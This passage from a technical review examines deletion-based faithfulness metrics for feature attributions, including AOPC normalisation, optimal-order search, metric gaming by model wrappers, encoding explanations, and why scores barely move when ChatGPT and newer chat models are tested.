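This seems to conflict with the large shifts that Hase and colleagues found on BoolQ, but the two experiments tested different things. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the metric could distinguish an attribution from increasingly scrambled copies of itself, and the differences were large. Hase and colleagues compared different methods, and looked at the size of the scores as well as their order. A plain deletion test on a text classifier can therefore expose an attribution that is mostly noise, but a gap of a few points between two reasonable methods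 is much weaker evidence that one is more faithful, because the gap may depend on how that particular model treats incomplete text.

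## Can a score be high for reasons other than faithfulness?

Deletion scores can mislead even when models handle missing inputs exactly as intended. Two equally faithful explanations can get different scores because the models they explain work differently. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two linear models. Each takes four inputs that are either present (1) or absent (0), multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Model A has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B has 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0 when all four inputs are present.

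The correct attribution for a linear model is each input's weight times its value. Removing the inputs of model A from largest to smallest attribution lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. For model B, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but B's gets a better comprehensiveness score because B relies mostly on one input. B's also does better on the version of sufficiency that removes the least important inputs first, scoring 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). A researcher may want to know how many inputs a model relies on, but Edin and colleagues argue that this should be measured separately, for example by the entropy of the attributions.

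The score also depends on how the model combines its inputs. The model from the first section, with two pairs of interchangeable inputs worth 0.7 and 0.3, follows an OR rule, so either member of a pair is enough. Its highest possible average drop is 0.60, which comes from removing the 0.7 pair and then the 0.3 pair, for drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. If the model followed an AND rule and needed both members of a pair, removing one input from the 0.7 pair and then one from the 0.3 pair would produce drops of 0.7 and 1.0, so the highest average would be 0.925.

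For each model, Edin and colleagues computed the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the inputs can reach. The last column shows where a raw score of 0.60 falls between those limits, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC | Position of a score of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Linear, B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
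| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | impossible |

A score of 0.60 is therefore perfect for the OR model, but even the worst explanation of the AND model scores higher.

Trained classifiers differ as much as these toy models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on the score was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

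Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading venues that compared AOPC scores across models without allowing for differences in the range of possible scores. In one of them, discussed in the previous section, Hase and colleagues compared ordinary and counterfactually trained classifiers. Some of the differences they found may therefore reflect a change in that range. The practice continues in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses AOPC-based comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how pruning attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of explanations. Pruning may also change the range of possible scores.

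### Rescaling to each model's limits

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose, normalized AOPC or NAOPC, rescales each score to the range that the model allows for that input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The formula printed in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative, but their algorithm correctly subtracts the lower limit. After rescaling, the correct attributions for both linear models score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, the best possible values.

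Finding the limits is hard. One can try every order of removing the words, but a text of just 12 words has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. It tries each word as the first to remove, keeps the few most promising choices, extends each by one word, keeps the best of those, and repeats until all the words are ordered. The search runs once for the upper limit and once for the lower.

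For most datasets, the search needed to keep only five partial orders at a time. With BERT on an A100 GPU, that search took about a minute for a text of 100 words or word pieces and about ten minutes for one of 512. The amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the search had to keep 1,000 partial orders before the limits stopped changing. Edin and colleagues suspect that the models trained on this dataset respond only when several particular words are missing together, and a search that keeps few partial orders can miss such combinations.

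They tested twelve models and eight attribution methods. The table gives the rank correlation between raw and normalized scores, where 1 means that rescaling left the order unchanged:

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
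| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalizing changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in every case except sufficiency on SNLI, though the difference was negligible for comprehensiveness on SST-2. It can still reorder methods within one model because each text has its own limits, and dividing by a narrow range gives a text more weight in the average. Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing for comparing models or judging whether a single score is high, but consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on one model.

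Large differences between models remained after rescaling. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may combine words in ways that violate the assumptions behind current methods. But a normalized score measures how close an explanation comes to the highest-scoring order, so 0.44 is evidence of an unfaithful explanation only if that order is a good explanation.

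### Searching for the highest score

Zhou and Shah (2022) introduced the beam search in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* as a way to produce explanations. Researchers usually design an attribution method around some idea of importance, such as sensitivity to small changes, and then check its comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah pointed out that computing these scores requires only the input, the explanation and the model, all of which are available when the explanation is made. One can therefore search directly for the explanation with the best score. They call a metric that allows this "solvable".

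For some metrics, the best-scoring explanation can be found without a search. Occlusion automatically gets a perfect score on the rank correlation with single-word drops, and no method can beat it on how often removing the top word flips the class. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, Zhou and Shah searched for the word order with the largest difference between the two, keeping 100 partial orders at a time. They explained a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on film-review sentences that averaged 19 words.

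They also tested the methods on classifiers for which they knew which words mattered. For these, they gave the reviews random labels and then planted text that revealed the label. One version added a sentence such as "A total waste of time" to the beginning or end of negative reviews and a favourable sentence to positive ones. Another changed small words and punctuation, for example using "a" in one class and "the" in the other. A classifier could then be accurate only by relying on the planted text. The last two columns give the average share of the words carrying this signal that a method ranked at the top:

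| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Planted sentences found | Changed small words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
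| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

SHAP scores a word by its average effect when added to many subsets of the other words. The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, and LIME took 4.75. A version that kept only one partial order took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on both target metrics.

*Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) did the same for images. It proved that finding the best deletion order is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in general. The paper's approach, TRACE, approximates that order. The simple version removes, at each step, the patch that lowers the probability most. The main version uses simulated annealing, which starts from one order and repeatedly swaps two patches, keeping the swaps that improve the score and occasionally one that doesn't.

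To check how close TRACE gets to the optimum, Wang and Wang divided images into only 16 patches. For each number of removed patches, they tried every possible set and recorded the best result, even if the sets didn't fit together into a single order. No order can beat this combined result, and TRACE almost matched it.

They then scored explanations by the gap between two deletion curves, one removing the least important of 49 patches first and the other removing the most important first. For the network ResNet-18, TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8, depending on what replaced the removed patches. The best existing method, Grad-CAM, scored between 16.2 and 17.4. Existing methods were therefore only about halfway to the best possible score, though they had seemed to be approaching it.

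### Best explanation or best answer to the test?

Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has little reason to prefer LIME to a word ranking that beats it on both. But a measure can stop being a good one once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. Their search also did best on a metric it had not optimised, the fraction of words removed before the class flips, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. If the search had exploited quirks of particular word combinations, shuffling its ranking slightly should have sharply worsened its scores. The scores fell a little faster than those of other methods but stayed the highest.

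This is good evidence against a crude form of cheating, but both checks still use the classifier's reaction to missing words. The planted-word tests are more independent, and the search did about as well as LIME on them. It was clearly the best method in one setting, where only positive reviews had a planted sentence, and found 92% of the words against 84% for LIME. Removing that sentence made a review look like one from the other class, so this setting closely matched the deletion test. When both classes had planted sentences, plain gradients found more of the words than the search did, despite having the lowest comprehensiveness of the real methods. Methods that scored higher on the deletion test therefore did not reliably find more of the words that mattered.

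For images, the removal order that scores best depends on the patch size. Wang and Wang looked at the order that lowered the probability fastest for a photograph of a crane. With 16 large patches, the top-ranked regions made sense. With smaller patches, the map became noisy, because a few small holes can disrupt the network even if they cover nothing relevant. The search for the fastest order then finds the patches whose removal is most disruptive rather than the patches the network used. They recommend removing large patches instead of pixels. They also prefer removing the least important patches first, or combining both directions, because a test that rewards early drops in probability also gives high scores to orders that disrupt the network this way.

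There may be no single best ranking even when unfamiliar inputs play no part. In the OR model, comprehensiveness is highest, at 0.60, when the first pair of inputs is ranked above the second, and that ranking has a sufficiency of 0.40. The best possible sufficiency, 0.325, requires one input from each pair at the top, and comprehensiveness then cannot exceed 0.425. Each ranking describes the model correctly in one respect, since the first shows which inputs one has to remove to change the output and the second shows which are enough to preserve it.

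Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Any metric defines an explanation, namely the one that scores best on it, and any attribution method can serve as a metric. For example, if we scored explanations by their distance from LIME's, LIME would score perfectly. Choosing comprehensiveness also means choosing a definition of importance, even if most people would dismiss the LIME metric as circular. Zhou and Shah therefore want researchers to show that an explanation helps with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness. Such tests would complement a faithfulness measure but could not replace it, because usefulness is not the same as faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment about highlighted punctuation showed.

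### When the method and the metric remove words in the same way

An attribution method can have an advantage on a metric if both use the same removal operator. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that this had led to a false conclusion about input marginalization. This form of occlusion replaces a word with alternatives generated by BERT and averages the resulting predictions, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each alternative. Its inventors wanted more natural sentences than deletion produces. They reported that it beat other forms of occlusion, but their metric also used BERT to replace words.

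Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, then added the simplest form of occlusion, which deletes the word and closes the gap, and a metric that removes words in the same way. These are the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Dataset and metric | Input marginalization | Occlusion by deleting the word |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, metric deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, metric replaces words using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
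| e-SNLI, metric deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, metric replaces words using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method won on the metric that removed words the same way it did. Among the four forms of occlusion tested, input marginalization ranked first on both datasets when the metric replaced words using BERT, and last on both when the metric deleted them. The result was similar on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the replacements. Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

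They used other tests to find out which method was better. They retrained classifiers after removing the 10, 20 or 30% of words that each method ranked highest, either by deleting them or by replacing them using BERT. The methods differed significantly in only one of the six comparisons. When the top 10% of words were deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for simple occlusion and 76.2% for input marginalization, where lower is better. Simple occlusion also agreed better with human annotations, although this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Finally, they gave the classifier's last layer random weights, which should change any explanation that depends on the classifier. Input marginalization's scores changed sign 62% of the time, compared with 71% for simple occlusion.

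When "hot" is removed from the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997, so a replacement sampled from BERT is nearly always the same word. The classifier's prediction then hardly changes, and "hot" gets an importance near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. This affects many words, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

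Realistic replacements did slightly but consistently improve the retraining test results of LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time. They didn't improve its agreement with people. The practical lesson from *Double Trouble* is to judge a method by at least one test that uses a different removal operator from the method's own.

### Changing the model to raise the score

The search methods improve a score by changing the explanation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, kept the explanation and changed the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states formally that comprehensiveness depends on only two model outputs, one for the full text and one for the text without the rationale. Someone who can control the second output can therefore control the score without changing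 the model's predictions on full texts.

Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around an ordinary BERT classifier. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether a text is a complete review, a rationale on its own or a review with its rationale missing, and it was right between 85 and 94% of the time on film reviews. The wrapper passes complete reviews to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations stay the same. It outputs 100% confidence in the original class for a rationale on its own and 0% for a review without its rationale.

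Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures. If the classifier's confidence in the full text is c, comprehensiveness can be at most c and sufficiency at most 1 − c, so their sum can't exceed 1. The results on film reviews were:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Comprehensiveness plus sufficiency | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
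| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random words scored far higher with the wrapper than LIME did without it. On BoolQ, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73, and LIME reached the maximum sum of 1.00.

Nobody is likely to deploy such a wrapper by accident, and it doesn't help someone compare two explanations of a fixed model. The experiment matters most for claims that a new model or training method makes explanations more faithful. A developer who optimises for comprehensiveness could get a milder version of the effect by training a model to lose confidence whenever its input looks incomplete. Rescaling scores to the model's limits would not expose the wrapper, because the wrapper reacts only to the rationales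 it learned to detect, and those would still score close to the top.

Hsia and colleagues argue that optimising for a benchmark is legitimate because benchmarks exist to encourage it, and that with a good benchmark, doing so produces real progress. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet required better computer vision, whereas raising comprehensiveness didn't require better explanations. They don't offer a repaired metric, but hope for a process like the one in privacy research, where people proposed and criticised many definitions before settling on differential privacy, a mathematically strict one. Benchmarks still treat higher scores as a sign of more faithful explanations, as *DocXEval* (2026) does with AOPC when evaluating explanations of models that process documents.

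### Explanations that encode the answer

In the cases above, the explanation at least had to contain words or pixels that affect the model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that an explanation can score well even if its contents are almost irrelevant, because the choice of which parts to keep can reveal the answer.

This can happen in methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses a few parts to keep, and a predictor sees only those parts and predicts the class. The predictor's accuracy is meant to measure whether the selected parts contain the evidence, but it can be high even when they don't, because the selector can identify the class itself and signal it through its choice. For example, it can always keep one pixel for a "3" and another for an "8". An image with 784 pixels provides more than enough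 signals for ten digits.

The explanation method L2X can encode the class in its choice of which pixels to keep. When allowed to keep a single pixel, it classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly. Retraining, as in ROAR, cannot expose this encoding, because the new network can learn it too.

Jethani and colleagues proposed evaluating with a different classifier, EVAL-X, which is trained on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. It learns what the visible parts indicate about the class but is never trained on the selector's code. F-Fidelity, described in the previous section, uses random gaps for a similar reason. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X fell to 11.4%, hardly better than guessing. The accuracy of another method, INVASE, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

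They also used random gaps to train the predictor in a new explanation method, REAL-X, so that the selector and predictor can't jointly learn a code. On digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, which is close to chance because about half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods on 50 of these X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 3.57 for L2X. The rankings are evidence that REAL-X's selections looked useful to experts, but they don't show that the selections were faithful.

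Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a feature the outcome depends on. Suppose a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's prognosis. The selector can use the blood test to choose the more informative image, pass only that image to the predictor, and leave the blood test out of the explanation. On three artificial datasets with a feature that played this role, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it between 24 and 62% of the time.

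Hsia and colleagues found that EVAL-X can also give high scores to unfaithful explanations. For each film review, they took the classifier's predicted label and picked the ten words most typical of reviews with that label, without using the classifier again. EVAL-X predicted the correct label from these words 83.7% of the time, while the classifier was 92.5% accurate on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so this explanation passed. The gap almost disappeared when they picked 100 words instead of ten.

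Words such as "superb" are real evidence that a review is positive, so they should score well under EVAL-X. But EVAL-X tests only whether the selected words support the label, and they can do so even if the original classifier didn't use them. A good result can rule out an arbitrary code such as a single pixel, but it is much weaker evidence of faithfulness.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem generally in terms of conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if the choice of parts provides information about the label beyond what the contents of those parts provide. Standard evaluations can then give it a better score than its contents alone would justify. In one task, Puli and colleagues found that explanations generated by a large language model encode, so the problem isn't confined to trained selectors.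 *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested standard attribution methods on artificial datasets with known logical rules. Several of them, including integrated gradients, rarely encoded information when the rules were simple but did so consistently with exclusive-or rules, where one input is uninformative without the other.

### Leaving out the evidence against

Attribution methods can also make a class look too likely by hiding the evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note stating that a patient "denies chest pain". From the full note, a model might estimate a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. An explanation for the class "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because it counts against readmission. The highest-scoring words then include "chest pain" without "denies", and the model's estimate from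 those words alone might rise to 80%.

Explanations from LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients can all score high for reasons other than faithfulness, because these methods compute importance for one chosen class. If a tester chooses the true label, the explanation can leak information that isn't in the input. Jethani and colleagues proved that a subset of the features can then predict the label better, on average, than all the features can. They observed this with many of these methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. Choosing the model's predicted class avoids that leak on average, but the explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it was.

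This is another possible reason for the negative sufficiency that DeYoung and colleagues found for LIME on BoolQ, where a few words made the classifier more confident than the whole passage did. It would also explain a result from TRACE, where removing the "unimportant" patches of a photograph substantially raised the probability of the predicted class. Some of those patches may have been evidence for other classes. In both cases, the explanation scores higher because it omits things that the model took into account.

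Jethani and colleagues recommend methods that aim to preserve the probabilities of all classes, such as SHAP-KL, which scores a set of features by how closely the probabilities it produces match those from the full input. SHAP-KL would keep "denies" because dropping it moves the estimate away from 55%. In their experiments, SHAP-KL and a faster variant generally didn't perform better than the full input. In the few cases where they did, the difference was small and consistent with estimation error.

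These methods did not always score best. When the older methods used the predicted class, REAL-X had the highest average log-likelihood on heart recordings, and the faster variant of SHAP-KL had the highest on retinal photographs. On discharge notes, LIME scored slightly better than SHAP-KL (−0.614 versus −0.618, where closer to zero is better). Explanations for a single class also have legitimate uses. For example, a chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. Jethani and colleagues say that the best way to evaluate such explanations is still an open question.

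## Why do the scores barely move when a chat model is tested?

A deletion test can also fail when the prediction hardly changes whichever words the tester removes, because good and bad explanations then get similar scores. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem in October 2023, when they applied the standard measures to ChatGPT.

Huang and colleagues used 100 film-review sentences and treated the confidence number that ChatGPT wrote as the model's prediction. ChatGPT also wrote an importance score for every word, before the prediction in the explain-first format and after it in the predict-first format. These scores are a self-explanation, an explanation that a language model writes about its own answer. They compared the self-explanations with occlusion and LIME, which they computed from the confidence numbers ChatGPT wrote.

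Asking ChatGPT for an explanation changed its predictions. It classified 92% of the sentences correctly when asked only for a prediction, 88% in the predict-first format and 85% in the explain-first format. Huang and colleagues therefore treated the two formats as two different models and ran all three methods separately on each. LIME still took about 20 minutes per explanation after they cut the number of altered copies from the software's default of 5,000 to an average of 183.

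| Format | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Class flips without the top word (higher is better) | Fraction removed before a flip (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Explain first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Explain first | Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
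| Predict first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Predict first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Predict first | Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 0.56 | −0.01 |

No method was best overall. LIME had the best sufficiency in both formats, and occlusion flipped the most predictions, but many of the gaps are tiny. With 100 sentences, the difference between 18% and 16% is two sentences. The comparison also lacks a random baseline, so the scores don't show whether any method did better than removing words in random order.

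The methods had similar scores but differed greatly in which words they marked as important. On ordinary classifiers, methods that differ this much usually get clearly different faithfulness scores. Huang and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The tests may be unable to distinguish good explanations of ChatGPT from bad ones, or all three methods may be mediocre and a much better explanation may exist. Most of their evidence supports the first possibility. A search for the highest-scoring word order, like the one Zhou and Shah ran on a smaller model, could check the second, but Huang and colleagues left it to later work.

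### Round numbers and tied words

ChatGPT mostly wrote round confidence values such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Removing a single word left the value unchanged for 82.6% of words in the explain-first format and 54.5% in the predict-first format, so occlusion gave those words a score of zero.

Huang and colleagues printed one full sequence of removals, for the sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever."

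| Removed at this step | Confidence afterwards | Drop from the full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.90 | – |
| ever | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| greatest | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| family-oriented | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| fantasy-adventure | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| the full stop, then *movies*, *of* and *the* | 0.50 each time | 0.40 each time |

The average drop over the nine removals is 0.26. Removing "greatest", the word that most obviously praises the film, lowers the score by only 0.1, while removing "One" lowers it by 0.3. This is possibly because "One of the … movies" usually contains a superlative, so the model could still predict the missing praise until "One" was removed. A single sequence can't confirm this, since five words were missing by that point.

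The score hardly depends on where an explanation ranks "greatest". If the confidence is 0.80 when only that word is missing, moving it from second place to first would raise the average drop only from 0.256 to 0.267. The order of the last four removals doesn't affect the score if the confidence stays at 0.50 throughout.

The self-explanations were just as coarse. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but the model used an average of only 2.72 different importance scores per sentence in the explain-first format and 5.69 in the predict-first format. Huang and colleagues ordered tied words randomly, so the tests partly measured an order the model had not given.

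One study included examples with three decimal places in the prompt to get finer scores. The model copied the format, but its scores were not as precise as the format implied. In the published conversation, it gave 15 of 25 words and punctuation marks the same score of 0.033, which was the score for "the" in one of the examples.

Huang and colleagues also attribute the near-zero rank correlations to ties. Without ties, occlusion would automatically score 1 on this measure. But random tie-breaking doesn't fully explain a score near zero. In an 18-word sentence where 15 words tie at zero and the other three cause a drop, the expected correlation is still about 0.42. If ten words tie at zero, it is above 0.7. Something else must have lowered the result, perhaps answers that varied between runs or a scoring error. The rank correlations are therefore the least trustworthy of their results.

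### How a fine-tuned classifier compares

For contrast, Huang and colleagues cite Zhou and Shah's results for a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, giving its average flip rate as about 25% and its rank correlation as about "0.5%". The second figure looks like a misprint, because a rank correlation is not a percentage and Zhou and Shah reported values from 0.16 to 0.53, apart from occlusion, which scores 1 automatically. The 25% flip rate fits only the better methods, since plain gradients flipped 10.5% of predictions.

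| Measure | LIME on ChatGPT (explain first, predict first) | LIME on RoBERTa | Random order on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.17, 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Sufficiency | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Class flips without the top word | 13%, 10% | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| Fraction removed before a flip | 0.50, 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation | −0.02, 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

On comprehensiveness, sufficiency and rank correlation, LIME on ChatGPT scored about as well as a random order did on RoBERTa. On the two measures based on flips, its scores fell between those of a random order and LIME on RoBERTa. LIME may still have beaten chance on ChatGPT, because each model has its own range of possible scores, as Edin and colleagues showed. The sentences also differed, since Zhou and Shah left out reviews with middling sentiment and Huang and colleagues kept them. When a model's confidence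 on the full text is low, deleting words can't reduce it as much.

Still, the differences between methods also shrank. LIME beat occlusion on comprehensiveness by 0.17 on RoBERTa, but by only 0.02 and 0.07 on ChatGPT. A flat score can have several causes, each needing a different remedy: the way the tester reads the prediction, the model's ability to cope without the missing words, or repeated evidence in the text.

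### A coarse written number

Newer models also give coarse confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78 to 92% of each model's ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 for 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

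Ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than ratings from 0 to 100 did. But a scale with 21 values is probably too coarse to detect the small effect of removing one word.

The wording of the request matters too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between the confidence values that models wrote in two prompt formats. Some of the gap between 82.6% and 54.5% unchanged predictions in ChatGPT may come from the prompt format rather than from how the model used the reviews.

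Using token probabilities would avoid the rounding. If removing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.93 to 0.91, the model may write 0.9 both times, but the drop is visible in the probabilities. Token probabilities may also measure certainty better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters wrote near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of their token probabilities was a much better predictor of which answers were correct. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) computes occlusion on Qwen and Llama models from class probabilities rather than from a number the model writes.

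Probabilities would also break most of the ties, though this can make a test look more informative than it is. If every removal changes the probability by less than 0.001, occlusion can rank all the words and get a perfect rank correlation, even though no removal made a practical difference. Some companies also don't provide probabilities. In a November 2026 study, two of the four hosted models, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, returned none.

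### Models that cope without the missing words

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured robustness to missing words, mostly without relying on the confidence that models state in writing. They removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns, from the inputs of eight language models. For six of the models, they could compare the probabilities of the possible answers. The main tasks were MNLI and ANLI, two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote ANLI's questions to try to fool strong models.

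The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remained, where 100% means no loss and 0% means guessing:

| Words removed | Six language models, MNLI | Six language models, ANLI | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, MNLI | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | 91–93% | 91–95% | – | – |
| Pronouns | 94–99% | 92–99% | – | – |
| Verbs | 64–79% | 49–64% | 81% | 66% |
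| Nouns | 47–70% | 14–29% | 72% | 24% |

The models' predictions depended on few of the determiners and pronouns, so an occlusion score close to zero for such a word is often correct. Many of ChatGPT's predictions may likewise have stayed the same because they didn't depend on the removed word. The models also kept most of their performance on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, after the removals.

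But RoBERTa did about as well as the language models, keeping 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI without nouns, slightly more than any of the six. This is evidence against the idea that chat models get flat scores simply because they are better than older classifiers at handling missing words. It isn't conclusive, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured accuracy over a dataset, and the probability a model gives the correct answer can fall while its prediction stays correct. They also didn't test the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

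*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing "the" from prompts had almost no effect on question answering, but removing "a" made the answers worse. The paper speculates that models use the positions of uninformative words to store intermediate results. If so, deleting "a" would really hurt performance, but the drop would not show that the word was evidence for the answer.

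A model can also answer correctly without the deleted text because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions about biomedicine, and five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance ability to separate "yes" from "no". A deletion test on the passages would give most explanations low scores. These low scores would be correct, because the models were mostly not relying on the passages.

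Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found the same with programming problems. They deleted more and more of the problem descriptions and ran the code that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in response. The code still passed the original tests in 85% of cases after what they report as the deletion of 90% of the prompt, although their procedure, which deletes a tenth of the *remaining* text at each of ten steps, would remove only about 65%. The prompts still contained the name of the function to write, which often revealed what the problem was. With a neutral name instead, the pass rate fell to 65%.

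Using token probabilities can't make these scores move much because the prediction is stable, but it can show that the stability is real and not caused by rounding.

### Models that give the same answer to everything

A model that does a task badly may also get flat scores, because it gives one default answer whatever the input. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found this on e-SNLI, the same kind of task as MNLI. Masking the words an explanation named changed at most 1% of Mistral-7B's answers, and masking every word changed none. On FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, masking the words with the highest attention weights changed 15.7% of Mistral's answers, but masking every word changed only 1.7%. With every word masked, the model apparently returned to its most common answer.

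This is unlikely to explain the ChatGPT results, since ChatGPT classified at least 85% of the reviews correctly in both formats. But it does affect newer models on harder tasks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same one answer to 87% of MNLI questions when the nouns were removed, up from 52% with the full text. Without the nouns, it kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy when judged by its answers alone, and 49% when they used the answer probabilities to correct for this preference. Token probabilities therefore help, because they can show a tester that a deletion affected the model even when its answer stays the same.

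Fayyaz and colleagues addressed this problem by fine-tuning the models on each task. Masking every word then changed 69% of Mistral's answers on e-SNLI, and the test could distinguish between explanations. Masking the words ranked highest by gradients changed 50% of answers, compared with 27% for random words and 16% for words from the model's self-explanations. As with the retraining methods, the fine-tuned model may not rely on the same words as the model people use.

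### Evidence that appears more than once

Repeated evidence, as in the earlier OR model, can keep scores flat even when the tester has exact probabilities. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing any one adjective leaves two others that support a positive prediction.

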